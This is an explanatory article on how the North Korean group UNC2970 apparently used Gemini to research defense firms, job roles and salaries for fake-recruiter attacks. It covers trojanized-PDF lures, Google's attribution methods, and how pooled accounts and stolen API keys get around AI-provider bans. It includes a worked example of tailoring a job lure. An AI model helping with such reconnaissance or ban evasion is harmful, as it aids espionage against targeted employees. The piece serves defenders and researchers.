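# How the North Korean group UNC2970 used Google's Gemini to research targets for fake-recruiter attacks

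## Who UNC2970 is and how its fake-recruiter attacks work

UNC2970 is a North Korean state-backed hacking group whose members pose as corporate recruiters. On 12 February 2026, Google reported that the group had used Gemini, Google's AI model, to look up defense and cybersecurity companies, their technical jobs and what those jobs pay. Google described this in one paragraph of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), where it also said it had disabled the assets the group used.

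Gemini is a family of general-purpose AI models and the assistant built on them. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks state-backed and criminal hackers and publishes reports on how they misuse Gemini. According to GTIG, UNC2970 used Gemini for reconnaissance, the stage before an attack in which the attacker learns about organizations and people to target. The group worked from open-source intelligence (OSINT), meaning information from public sources such as company sites, job advertisements and professional profiles.

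UNC2970 used the research for a kind of attack it had carried out for years with no reported help from AI. Someone from the group offers a job to an employee of a company the group wants to hack, and files sent with the offer install malware on the employee's computer.

### What the label means

"UNC" is short for "uncategorized", a label used by Mandiant, a security company that Google now owns. Mandiant's analysts give a UNC number to a cluster of activity that they cannot yet tie to an established group. A cluster is a set of break-ins that look like the work of the same people because they share servers, malicious software or working habits. *APT43* (Plan, Ta and colleagues, 2023) explained that Mandiant often lacks the evidence to attribute activity to a specific group, and that a cluster can "graduate" to a name as observations accumulate.

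In July 2022 Mandiant described a fake-job operation by a cluster it tracked as UNC4034. It later merged that cluster into UNC2970 because the two shared enough servers, tools and methods, according to *Stealing the LIGHTSHOW (Part One)* (Mandiant, 2023). In the same report Mandiant suspected "with high confidence" that UNC2970 was the same as TEMP.Hermit, a cluster of North Korean activity that dates back to at least 2013 and has mostly targeted South Korea. Eighteen months later, Mandiant's *An Offer You Can Refuse* (Galli, Ion and colleagues, 2024) made only the weaker claim that the activities of the two overlap, and still called UNC2970's link to North Korea a suspected one. By February 2026 Google had dropped that qualifier and called the group government-backed.

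Outside Google, readers are most likely to see the name Lazarus Group. MITRE, an American nonprofit that keeps a public catalogue of hacking groups, attributes Lazarus to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a North Korean intelligence agency, and says in its entry *Lazarus Group* that the group has been active since at least 2009. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Aim at European Drone Companies* also lists the names Diamond Sleet, Hidden Cobra and Zinc for Lazarus. Microsoft uses the name Diamond Sleet and previously used Zinc. Mandiant noted in 2023 that one of its UNC2970 cases overlapped with attacks Microsoft had described under the name Zinc.

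In 2020, the security company ClearSky coined the name Operation Dream Job for a campaign of attacks that lure victims with prestigious jobs. ESET, a Slovak security company, attributes the campaign to Lazarus. Mandiant found "multiple overlaps" between UNC2970's operations and what ClearSky, Google and the security company Proofpoint had published about Operation Dream Job.

These names do not match exactly, partly because each company sees different victims and uses its own rules to decide what counts as one group. North Korean groups are also hard to tell apart because, according to MITRE, the country's hacking units form and reorganize as national priorities shift, and they often share staff, servers and malicious software. Two companies can therefore agree on what happened in an attack and still file it under different names.

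The mismatch also means that facts reported under one name may not apply to another. The name Lazarus covers the hackers behind the destructive 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and large bank and cryptocurrency thefts, but Mandiant's two reports on UNC2970 don't attribute any of these to that group. The two labels overlap much more for fake job offers. ESET cites Mandiant's 2024 report on UNC2970 as a description of the tools Lazarus used in Operation Dream Job that year.

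A fake job offer alone is not enough to identify UNC2970. Kimsuky, a different North Korean group, attacked the German weapons manufacturer Diehl Defence by offering its employees jobs with American defense contractors, according to a *Der Spiegel* report cited by Kaspersky ICS CERT (2024).

### One attack from start to finish

UNC2970 begins an attack by choosing a company and someone who works there. Mandiant's two reports mostly describe who was targeted rather than how the group chose them. In June 2022, Mandiant caught UNC2970 attacking an American technology company and suspected that the group was specifically targeting security researchers, whose job is to study hackers. The group had previously targeted defense companies, and it later attacked media organizations in the United States and Europe.

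In June 2024 Mandiant responded to an intrusion aimed at a multinational energy company, and later that month it found more fake job offers in the names of an energy company and an aerospace organization. Galli and colleagues listed victims in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Cyprus, Sweden, Germany, Singapore, Hong Kong and Australia. The fake jobs were senior or managerial, which the researchers took as a sign that UNC2970 wanted information that only higher-level employees can see.

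Next, the attacker needs a persona, an invented identity to write under. In the campaign Mandiant described in 2023, UNC2970 kept a set of LinkedIn accounts that posed as recruiters and imitated real people. Mandiant called the accounts well designed and "professionally curated". A target who looked up the recruiter might well have found a real person with a matching career.

The first message came over LinkedIn, where recruiters often contact strangers. After some conversation, the supposed recruiter tried to move to WhatsApp. Mandiant gives no reason for the move, but neither LinkedIn nor the victim's employer can easily monitor a private chat. In the 2024 case, the group used email and WhatsApp. In at least one case, security software caught the malicious file, but the "recruiter" kept chatting and asked the victim for screenshots of the warning.

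The attackers then sent a lure, a message or document meant to get the victim to act. It was usually a job description, though one victim received what looked like a skills test for the application. In a 2024 attack, the victim received a password-protected archive over WhatsApp. It held a PDF of the job description and the only program that would open it.

The program was a copy of SumatraPDF, a free document viewer, that the attackers had trojanized by hiding malicious code in it. The viewer showed the victim the job description he expected and, in the background, installed a backdoor, a program that lets an outsider send commands to the computer. Mandiant stressed that SumatraPDF itself had no flaw and that nobody had broken into the project. The attack worked only if the victim opened the file with the supplied program, which is why the group put so much effort into the conversation beforehand.

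Once the group has installed a backdoor, it can explore the victim's system. The tools that Mandiant found in 2022 could record keystrokes, take a screenshot every few seconds and copy files. In at least one case, the intruders used a compromised account in the victim organization's device-management service to send malicious software to more of its computers.

Mandiant describes the break-ins in much more detail than the thefts, and neither report lists what UNC2970 took. Every company that has studied these attacks has reached roughly the same conclusion, that the group wants secrets, but they infer this from whom it targets and what its tools can do.

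### Tailoring before Gemini

Google's paragraph links UNC2970's Gemini research to "tailored" personas. Mandiant had already seen the group adapt fake job descriptions to particular targets in the campaign it reported in March 2023. In an example from the 2024 report, Galli and colleagues found the genuine advertisement behind one lure and compared the two texts. The lure was a file named for a vice-presidency of business development at "BAE", presumably the defense company BAE Systems.

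The differences were slight. The group's version left out the original's requirement for "United States Air Force or highly comparable experience" and its preferred location of McLean, Virginia. Galli and colleagues thought such changes were probably meant to fit the job more closely to the victim's profile. A second archive, built the same way, held a job description that matched a genuine one from the nuclear energy sector.

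To create this lure, the group had to find a real opening at a credible company and at the right level of seniority, and know enough about the recipient to see which requirements would discourage him. Both kinds of information can come from public sources. The writing took almost no effort because an actual employer had already written the job description.

All this happened by mid-2024, more than a year before the last quarter of 2025, which Google's February 2026 report covers. Neither of Mandiant's reports mentions AI. The group may still have used it, but copying an advertisement and deleting two lines hardly needs AI. UNC2970 already had the idea of tailoring its offers, and the ability to do so, before the Gemini use that Google describes.

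### The campaign in 2025 and 2026

Fake job offers from North Korea continued after Mandiant's second report, but the companies that described the later attacks used the names Lazarus and Operation Dream Job. In October 2025, ESET reported that attacks on three European companies had begun in late March of that year. The targets were a metal engineering firm in southeastern Europe, and an aircraft-parts manufacturer and a defense company in central Europe. ESET did not see the first contact with the victims, but judged that the attackers had probably got in with the usual lucrative job offer, decoy job description and trojanized PDF reader.

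At least two of the three companies work on drones, and one piece of the malware had "Drone" in its internal name. ESET hypothesized that the attackers were probably after drone designs and manufacturing know-how, at a time when North Korea was reportedly building a factory to mass-produce drones. The attackers may have had other motives, since the three companies make military equipment, or parts for it, of types used in Ukraine while North Korean soldiers were fighting on the Russian side.

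In August 2026, the Israeli security company Check Point described a further wave of attacks in its report *Shattering the Dream*. The campaign had been active since early 2026 and mainly targeted aerospace and aviation organizations, according to SecurityWeek's *Fresh Windows Zero-Day Exploited in North Korean Cyberattacks*. The attackers advertised jobs at Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, and had confirmed targets in France, Germany, Brazil and India, according to Paganini's *North Korean Lazarus Group Uses Windows Zero-Day in Operation Dream Job* (2026).

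They also used the name of Enveil, an American data-security company. The false Lockheed Martin and Enveil postings got past Google's filters and ranked high in search results, according to TechRadar's *This North Korean recruitment scam was so convincing it even fooled Google*. A candidate who searched for the job before replying could therefore have found a posting that seemed to confirm it was real.

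The new technical element was a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. The flaw was in Windows, and it let attackers who already had some access to a computer take full control of it. Microsoft fixed it on 11 August 2026. The attacks still began in much the same way. SC Media's *DPRK's Lazarus Group exploits Windows zero-day in backdoor campaign* describes a supposed recruiter who contacts the victim through direct messages or a platform such as LinkedIn and tells them to download a PDF with details of the job.

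SecurityWeek calls one of the backdoors ForestTiger, which is Microsoft's name for the program that ESET had found in the 2025 attacks and traced back to 2022.

The evidence is not quite enough to attribute the 2026 wave of attacks to UNC2970. Check Point Research's summary calls the wave "Lazarus-linked", and Lazarus is a broader label than UNC2970. SC Media reported that the attackers reused MISTPEN, the backdoor that Mandiant had found in UNC2970's trojanized viewer in 2024. This makes a link to UNC2970 plausible, but North Korean units share such programs, so different people may have carried out the attacks. It is also unclear whether anyone used Gemini to prepare them.

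### Two other North Korean job operations

News coverage often confuses UNC2970's attacks with two other North Korean operations that also involve jobs. In one, the IT-worker scheme, people working for the state apply for and take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, mainly to earn money for the government through their salaries. They hide their location with "laptop farms", where accomplices keep the computers that employers send out, so they seem to be working from the right country. By August 2026 the scheme had spread beyond IT to jobs in healthcare and sales, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026).

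The other operation is harder to tell apart from UNC2970's, because the North Koreans behind it also pose as employers, but they target software developers to steal cryptocurrency. *North Korean phishing scheme targets hundreds of workers* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) describes one such group, which Proofpoint tracks as UNK_DeadDrop. It approached developers with fake jobs, much as Lazarus does. The scheme targeted hundreds of workers, whereas the Mandiant and ESET reports each describe attacks on a handful of companies. The larger number fits the group's aim, because it can profit from almost any developer who holds cryptocurrency, while spies seeking drone designs need to reach one of the few people with access to them.

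Spying and stealing overlap somewhat, since ESET lists financial gain as a secondary goal of Operation Dream Job, after espionage. The distinction still affects how to read Google's February 2026 paragraph, because a North Korean seeking a job under a false name also has good reason to look up job roles and salaries. Such queries alone would not show whether the user planned to pose as a recruiter or an applicant. Google attributes them to UNC2970, whose members pose as recruiters.

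## What the group asked Gemini for

According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, UNC2970 used Gemini in late 2025 to combine public information and "profile high-value targets" for reconnaissance and campaign planning. The group looked up major companies in the defense and cybersecurity industries, and it also researched particular technical jobs and what they pay.

Google published none of the group's prompts and none of Gemini's answers. It also did not give exact dates or the number of accounts, or name any victims or the companies that UNC2970 looked up. The same report gives more detail about some other groups. It includes a sample prompt for APT31, a Chinese group. It also describes how UNC6418, a group Google has not tied to any country, used Gemini to look for email addresses and soon afterwards sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware,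 to every account it had looked for. Google does not link UNC2970's research to any later attack in this way, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group used it in an attack, or in which ones.

It is also unclear whether the "high-value targets" were companies or people. Google's details are about companies and types of job, and include no search for a named person. By contrast, Google says that Temp.HEX, a Chinese group, used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on specific individuals. UNC2970 may have looked for individuals elsewhere, most obviously on LinkedIn, where it had long kept its fake recruiter accounts.

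### What each kind of query could supply

Google doesn't explain how UNC2970 used Gemini's answers. But Mandiant's accounts of earlier attacks make it fairly clear what a fake recruiter needs to know, and the group's queries match those needs well.

Information about companies helps an attacker decide where to look for secrets. Anyone can name the largest defense companies without AI, but it takes more work to find out which division builds a certain component, which supplier makes the difficult part of it, and who has just won a contract for the next version. These facts are often public but scattered across press releases, trade magazines and job advertisements. Attackers find AI models useful for tasks like combining them, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS.

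Researching a company could help UNC2970 choose either a victim or a company to impersonate. To pose convincingly as a recruiter for a well-known company, the group has to know what that company makes, where it has offices and whom it hires. Google calls the activity "target profiling", which suggests the group was looking for victims, but it also links the research to the creation of personas, which fits preparation for posing as recruiters.

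UNC2970 is known for attacking the defense sector, so its interest in cybersecurity companies is less obvious. One possible explanation is that it has targeted security researchers before. Cybersecurity companies know which hacking tools defenders have already discovered, and some have access to their customers' networks. A cybersecurity company would also be a believable fake employer for almost anyone who works with computers.

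Job roles matter to an attacker because employees of the same company have access to different things. An engineer may be able to open design files that a colleague in sales never sees, while a system administrator may be able to open nearly everything. Knowing the roles helps the attacker decide whose computer to target. It also helps the attacker write a convincing job description, with the usual title, software and qualifications. A radar engineer would quickly become suspicious of a recruiter who asked for the wrong skills.

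The fake jobs that Mandiant found in 2024 were senior or managerial, while Google mentions technical roles. UNC2970 may have widened its targeting, but many senior jobs are also technical, and one phrase from Google is not enough to establish a change.

Other attackers have asked AI models for more than job roles. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described some who asked for the hierarchy of departments in large companies, including finance, internal security and human resources. One attacker tried to find out the exact make and model of a target's computer and asked for photos of the person using it. Google did not name UNC2970 in either case. Its February report mentions mapping hierarchies and finding decision-makers only as things AI models let attackers in general do.

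Salary information helps an attacker decide how much pay to offer. It has to be high enough that a person with a good job will answer a stranger, but an offer that is too generous gives the attacker away. The U.S. Army warns current and former government employees about foreign intelligence services, particularly China's, that pose as headhunters and consulting firms, and it lists a disproportionately high salary for the role as a warning sign. The believable range differs by job, seniority and country, and a hacker in North Korea is unlikely to know from experience what a systems engineer earns in Virginia or Bavaria. Salaries can also show which of two similar titles is more senior, and so which would look like a promotion.

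To see how these facts combine, suppose a Dutch company makes motors for military drones. A trade magazine reports that the company has won a contract for a quieter model. Its job advertisements show that one team designs the motor's control electronics, and they name the software the team uses. A public salary survey puts a senior engineer in that field at about €80,000 a year. The attacker now knows which team has the designs and roughly what its members earn.

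Next, the attacker looks for a larger company that such an engineer might like to join, and finds one advertising for a team leader. The attacker copies the advertisement, removes a requirement that few of the Dutch engineers would meet and sets the pay at €92,000. The offer, based entirely on public facts, would look like a sensible next step to an engineer on the team, with 15% more money for somewhat more responsibility.

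After searching for companies, roles and salaries, the group would still have to do most of the attack, from finding a particular engineer to getting that person to open a file. The searches help it write the first message and the job description, but help much less with the rest.

### Whether Gemini wrote the lures

Google says that UNC2970 was gathering "the necessary components" for tailored personas and identifying potential soft targets, meaning ones that are easy to break into. It doesn't say that Gemini invented a persona or wrote a message to a victim. This is easy to miss because the paragraph on UNC2970 comes under the heading "Phishing Augmentation". That section opens by describing how attackers in general use AI models to write polished lures and keep up long, believable conversations with victims.

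Google usually reports when it has seen a group use Gemini for writing or for inventing a persona. In the paragraph just before the one on UNC2970, Google Threat Intelligence Group says that APT42, a hacking group backed by the Iranian government, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the person to respond. APT42 also looked up official email addresses and researched potential business partners to find a credible reason for getting in touch. Google Threat Intelligence Group had already reported in November 2025 that APT42 used Gemini to write and edit phishing material, in which it often posed as people from prominent think tanks.

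The same November report describes similar behavior by another North Korean group, UNC1069, which steals cryptocurrency. The group used Gemini to research cryptocurrency and find out where wallet programs store their data. It also used Gemini to write lures about cryptocurrency and, in Spanish, work-related excuses and requests to reschedule meetings. Google saw the Spanish messages as an example of how attackers overcome a language barrier and reach more victims. UNC1069 also tried to get Gemini to help write cryptocurrency-stealing code and a fake software-update notice that would collect passwords.

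Google does not mention UNC2970 using Gemini to write its lures, which is some evidence that the group did not do so, or at least that Google did not see it. This evidence is weak, because Google's single paragraph leaves out a great deal and UNC2970 could have used another company's model. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) judged in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) that North Korean hackers were likely using AI tools other than Gemini to produce phishing lures and profile photos for fake personas. It reported that APT43, a North Korean spying group, had visited several AI image generators, including some that make realistic portraits. In The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding*, John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, described North Korea and Iran as early adopters of AI for social engineering, the manipulation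 of people into helping an attacker. But Hultquist was comparing countries, and a practice common among North Korean hackers does not prove that UNC2970 followed it.

Some news coverage did not distinguish between research and writing. The Hacker News (2026) wrote that the activity allowed the group "to craft tailored phishing personas", although Google had only described collecting material for them. TechAfrica News (2026) wrote that UNC2970 had used AI for "tailored phishing efforts" as well as for profiling defense targets. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reported that the group used Gemini to "plan attacks on cybersecurity defense companies". This is close to Google's phrase about campaign planning, but it merges the cybersecurity and defense industries and suggests that Google knows of planned attacks on particular companies. The Record avoided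 these problems by mostly quoting Google's paragraph.

### The same questions in January 2025

Google had described North Korean use of Gemini a year earlier, in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*. It found that nine North Korean-backed groups had used the model. Their research subjects included companies in 11 sectors and 13 countries, the American and South Korean militaries, and German defense organizations. They also asked about South Korea's nuclear power plants, including their locations and security. Gemini answered with public information that Google considered easy to find with an ordinary web search.

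One of the nine groups asked about companies and organizations in a range of industries and regions. Some of its queries were about organizations it had already tried to attack with phishing and malware, in campaigns that Google Threat Intelligence Group had detected and disrupted. This overlap is good reason to read the queries as reconnaissance. Google reports no comparable overlap for UNC2970 in 2026. The North Korea chapter of the 2025 report doesn't mention UNC2970, so it is unclear whether UNC2970 was one of the nine.

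The 2025 report also describes questions that look much like UNC2970's. A North Korean group researched average salaries for specific jobs and asked about jobs on LinkedIn. Google judged that the group was probably supporting the IT-worker scheme, and did not connect the questions with fake recruiters.

Both readings can be right, because a fake recruiter and a fake applicant research the same job market. They both look up what a job pays, so that the salary they offer or ask for seems normal, and read job advertisements for the skills employers want, to use in a lure or a résumé. Google conceded that many of the questions it saw would be common for anyone looking for work. In May 2026 it said more broadly that attackers mostly use AI models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting.

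The rest of the user's activity distinguishes the two operations. The group in the 2025 report also had Gemini draft cover letters and proposals in response to job descriptions, which a fake recruiter would have little use for. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found a similar pattern among users of its own models. Some operators tried to automate writing résumés for specific job descriptions and asked about tools for tracking many applications at once. In another investigation, OpenAI found accounts that produced résumés, online profiles and cover letters for fictitious applicants. The people behind these accounts used remote-access software and internet phone lines that mostly appeared to be in the United States, as someone who needed to appear to live there would.

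The operators who automated résumés also used OpenAI's models to write text that resembled job postings, aimed at contractors in different parts of the world. An analyst who saw only the postings might well have mistaken them for the work of a group like UNC2970.

Google published much less context for UNC2970. It mentions no résumés, cover letters or job postings. The choice of companies slightly supports Google's interpretation that the group was researching targets, since many defense jobs require a security clearance or on-site work, which makes them hard to get for a North Korean who applies remotely under a false name. Cybersecurity companies are weaker evidence, because they hire plenty of remote staff. Google's interpretation therefore depends mainly on who was asking. A group that poses as recruiters has an obvious use for research into technical jobs and their pay, but if the user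 were unknown, the same questions could just as easily have come from an engineer looking for a better job.

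## How Google identified the activity and responded

Google has described only in general terms how it finds state-backed hackers on Gemini. In January 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it uses "a wide variety of technical signals" to track these groups and their infrastructure, such as the servers they work from. It then matches those signals to activity on Google's services. Once it has linked a group to activity on Gemini, analysts review the group's prompts with help from a language model.

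For its January 2025 report, Google started with groups it already knew and then looked at what they had asked Gemini. The report does not describe searching through everyone's conversations for suspicious questions.

Google does not list the signals it used to identify the activity, but other companies have given examples. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Anyone who had studied those messages would have the address, so OpenAI could find the account by searching for that address among its users.

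Google can look for such matches in more places than most AI developers because it also runs an email service and owns Mandiant. According to CyberInsider, Google's September 2026 report on AI misuse drew on Mandiant's investigations, Google's tracking of hackers, and activity its platform defenses had detected. For example, a server address recovered from a victim's computer could lead Google to a Gemini account that had connected from the same server.

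### What outsiders cannot check

Google has not published the evidence that ties these accounts to UNC2970, so readers can't check the attribution themselves. It gives no email or server addresses and doesn't say how confident it is. Elsewhere in the February 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group calls some activity only "likely associated" with APT41, a Chinese group. It uses no such qualifier for UNC2970, which suggests that its analysts were fairly sure.

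Outsiders can't check whether Google identified the right North Korean group, which is the most important uncertainty in its account. The country's hacking units share servers and staff, so a technical match might point to North Korea without showing which unit used Gemini. If the users actually belonged to the IT-worker scheme, there might be no fake recruiters involved.

Google's analysis deserves some trust for good reasons. Its Mandiant unit has investigated UNC2970's break-ins directly, so Google probably knows the group's habits as well as any private company does. Google also has a reason to keep its evidence secret, since publishing the signals would show the group what to change. But no other company can see the accounts, so nobody outside Google can repeat the analysis.

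### Why the questions give little away

Google says the activity "blurs the distinction between routine professional research and malicious reconnaissance". Engineers, students, journalists and investors have legitimate reasons to ask what defense companies pay, and real recruiters do much the same research as a group impersonating recruiters.

The small number of spies makes the problem worse. Suppose that 1,000,000 people ask an AI model about defense jobs and pay, and that 50 of them are spies. A filter that catches 90% of the spies and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 45 spies and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in 220 flagged people would be a spy.

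These numbers are invented and probably overstate the filter's accuracy, because a spy and an engineer can type exactly the same question. The filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 22,000 for even half of the people it flags to be spies.

Now suppose that investigators know of a server the spies use. Sixty of the million people have connected through it, and 40 of those are spies. The same filter would flag 36 of the spies and probably none of the other 20 people. It works no better than before, but most of the people it examines are spies. An investigator who picked one of the 60 at random, without reading any questions, would pick a spy two times out of three.

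Identifying the account therefore matters more than judging the question. But this approach can miss people. In the example, the investigators would never look at the ten spies, out of 50, who connected in some other way. Similarly, Google can only report the UNC2970 users it managed to link to the group, and there may have been others.

### What Google did about it

Google says it disabled "the assets associated with this activity". It doesn't define "assets" in the paragraph on UNC2970, but elsewhere in the report it mentions disabling "projects and accounts". It also doesn't say when it acted, how long the group had been using Gemini by then, or whether it warned the companies that UNC2970 had looked up.

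It is unclear whether Gemini refused any of the group's requests. In the February report, Google Threat Intelligence Group says that some hackers' activity triggered the model's safety responses, and that the hackers' mistakes in covering their tracks allowed Google to take broader action against their campaigns. But these statements come at the end of a section about hackers who used Gemini for coding, so they may not apply to UNC2970.

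Google says that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used the findings to improve Gemini and its classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or answers into categories such as harmless and suspicious. The company wants Gemini to "refuse to assist with these types of attacks" in future.

That is believable for requests that reveal their purpose. In January 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a hacker who asked Gemini for code to flood websites with traffic and knock them offline. Gemini declined, and the hacker abandoned the session. Later that year UNC795, a Chinese group, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research, but Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create things that broke Google's rules.

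UNC2970's questions are different because they are harmless in themselves. If Gemini refused to say what a radar engineer earns, it would turn away many engineers, and the group could still find the answer on a salary website. Training the model to refuse such questions would therefore do little to stop this kind of research.

A classifier that looked at an account's whole history might do somewhat better. It could detect, for instance, that someone had researched pay at dozens of defense companies and then asked for a message to an engineer at one of them. But a defense recruiter's account would have much the same history.

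The findings may be more useful for recognizing the group when it comes back. After disabling an account, Google still has details of how someone registered it and where they connected from, which could help it spot the next one. Google doesn't say it used UNC2970's accounts this way, but doing so would fit the method it described in 2025.

### What a ban cannot stop

Losing an account inconveniences a hacking group, but UNC2970 could have continued its research with other tools. Anyone can find company websites, job advertisements and salary surveys with a search engine, and many other AI models can summarize them.

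Other developers' reports suggest that hackers move between AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of cases in which people appeared to use several AI models for one operation. One was a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, that had returned after an earlier disruption. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, again describes the use of multiple models and adds that such activity rarely stays on one platform. When a banned group moves to another company's model, Google can no longer see the group's prompts.

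Bans also work less well when hackers can get access anonymously. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a growing market in tools and services for this. Some create new accounts automatically, so losing one hardly matters. Others send many people's requests through a shared pool of accounts, which makes it harder to tell who asked what. In this context, Google named only Chinese hacking groups, not UNC2970.

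Pooled accounts are a more serious problem than an ordinary change of account because they undermine how Google identifies users. If a hundred strangers share an account, linking it to one hacking group is weak evidence of who typed any given question. Google suggests that AI developers study network data associated with the services that pool accounts, so they can look for those services when they can't identify individual customers.

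Stolen access causes a similar problem. When hackers use a stolen key, the code that connects a customer's software to an AI model, their activity appears to come from the key's rightful owner, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Demand for such access seems to be rising. Black-market prices for AI accounts and developers' login details more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, a summary of Google's September 2026 report.

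UNC2970 would hardly need to pay for anonymous access to look up salaries, because a new free account would be enough for a few dozen harmless-looking questions. Paying makes sense when a hacker wants to send thousands of requests, or requests that would quickly get an account banned.

### What other AI developers disclose

Anthropic publishes much more about individual cases than Google did about UNC2970. One case in its September 2026 report is a Russian spying operation it calls GTG-20006. Like the North Korean attackers in ESET's 2025 report, these hackers were interested in drones. Anthropic identified more than 20 organizations they had targeted and found that they had copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components.

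Anthropic also gives some of its reasons for blaming Russia. One of the operators spoke Russian and used a known nickname, and the choice of targets and methods fitted Russian state spying. The company names the hackers' malicious programs and, for several of its cases, publishes technical traces that other organizations can search for on their networks. In a separate case about Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic, it says a tip from an outside group of investigators started its inquiry.

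Part of the difference comes from what each company could see. The Russian hackers used Claude to build their tools and run parts of the break-ins, so a record of the attack passed through Anthropic's systems. As far as Google has reported, UNC2970 only used Gemini for research. Google would have had to find the later stages of any attack by other means, and there may have been no victims to count. This doesn't explain why Google withheld the number of accounts and gave no example prompts.

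One advantage of Google's reports is that they use names with a long history. A reader who looks up UNC2970 will find Mandiant's descriptions of the group's fake recruiters and malicious files going back years. Anthropic uses internal labels for people it has seen misusing AI, so they are hard to connect with earlier attacks unless Anthropic adds a better-known name. It did this for GTG-20006, which it linked to public reporting on a group called Midnight Blizzard.

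OpenAI is usually more open than Google about the limits of its evidence. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two sets of accounts that probably came from China. OpenAI says the users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and hid their location, and that those in one set used terms typical of China's public security system, but it could not establish exactly which institution those users worked for. It rated that operation's impact at the lowest of six levels because it found no sign that the posts had spread beyond one platform.

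OpenAI's next report, in October 2026, covered Russian and Iranian propaganda, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The closest comparison for North Korean hackers is an older case in OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025). The company describes banning accounts potentially associated with two North Korean groups after a tip from another company in the industry. According to OpenAI, the users wanted several kinds of help, including with phishing aimed at cryptocurrency investors.

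While asking for help with their code, the users also revealed web addresses where they stored malicious programs that security companies did not seem to know about. OpenAI passed the addresses on, and several companies' products now detect the programs. Google probably learned nothing comparable from UNC2970's questions that it could share with other defenders, although the targeted companies would have found it useful to know that the group was researching them.

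AI developers' publications on North Korea and recruitment are mostly about fake applicants. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes how two groups of remote IT workers, Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet, use AI to invent identities and deceive employers. CyberScoop names a third group from Microsoft's report, Sapphire Sleet, and says that North Korean operatives also use AI to research targets. Google has moved on to reporting more technical attacks. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) says that Google's November 2026 report covers a suspected North Korean cluster, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, which exploited AI coding assistants to spread malware at cryptocurrency organizations.

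OpenAI's investigation of fake applicants, described in *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), started from behavior instead of a known group. The company matched what users were doing to methods that Microsoft and Google had already attributed to North Korean IT workers. This worked because few honest people need résumés for a series of invented applicants. But OpenAI could not determine the users' locations or nationalities.

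## How much the AI research helped

Google has not published an estimate of how much Gemini helped UNC2970, or figures for the time the group saved, the messages it sent or the victims it reached. Any estimate has to rely on indirect evidence, mainly Google's general statements about state hackers, its reports on other groups, and research on phishing.

### Google's two claims

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that AI models let attackers move from reconnaissance to active targeting "at a faster pace and broader scale". But it also said that it had not yet seen any state-backed group gain breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally change the threat.

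If AI mostly saves work, it can make a group more dangerous without teaching it anything new. For example, the group might prepare ten fake job offers in the time it once needed for five. Google calls this kind of improvement a productivity gain. Companies can resist the extra five offers in the same way as the others, for instance by teaching employees never to use a program sent by a recruiter to open a file.

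Approaching more people also helps spies less than it helps most criminals. A criminal who sends a million emails loses little if half the recipients report them. But if UNC2970 approached every engineer at a drone manufacturer, one of them would probably tell the security department, and the company would warn the rest.

Google's claim about pace and scale is about attackers in general, not UNC2970 in particular. It appears in a different part of the report from the paragraph on UNC2970, and mostly describes what AI allows attackers to do. The only thing Google says about UNC2970's use of Gemini is that it supported the group's planning and reconnaissance. Google also calls AI models "essential tools" for state-backed hackers, including for targeting. That is hard to reconcile with UNC2970's history, because the group found and fooled its targets for years with no reported help from AI.

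Three months earlier, Google Threat Intelligence Group had said that attackers no longer used AI just for productivity gains, but it was referring to malicious software that uses AI to change its own behavior while it runs. UNC2970 used Gemini in a much more ordinary way, to look up companies and salaries.

### Cases with a clearer link to attacks

Google Threat Intelligence Group said that in late 2025 it came to better understand how misuse of Gemini leads to real attacks, because it had seen direct and indirect links between the two. The same report gives two examples of such links.

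The stronger case is UNC6418, the group of unknown origin that sent phishing messages to every account it had looked for with Gemini. It had searched for login details as well as email addresses, and its phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defense sector. The match between its searches and its targets is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it shows that the searches were part of preparing an attack. It doesn't prove that Gemini supplied the addresses, because Google doesn't say how Gemini responded.

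The link between research and attacks is looser for Temp.HEX, the Chinese group that compiled information on individuals, including some in Pakistan, and on the structure of separatist organizations in various countries. Google saw no direct targeting as a result of this research, but the group included similar targets in Pakistan in its campaign shortly afterwards. These were not necessarily the same people, and a group that wants to spy on Pakistan would research and attack Pakistanis even if the research were useless.

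Google reports neither kind of link for UNC2970. To match the UNC6418 case, Google would have to show, for example, that the group asked Gemini about a particular job at a particular company and then sent someone a fake offer for it.

The lack of a known link between the research and an attack is only weak evidence that the research didn't lead to one. UNC6418 targeted email accounts, and Google runs one of the world's largest email services, so Google had a good chance of noticing. UNC2970 has often approached its victims on LinkedIn and WhatsApp, which belong to other companies. Google might learn of such an attack only if a victim hired Mandiant or uploaded the malicious file to a service that Google can search.

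### The fake-job attacks of 2026

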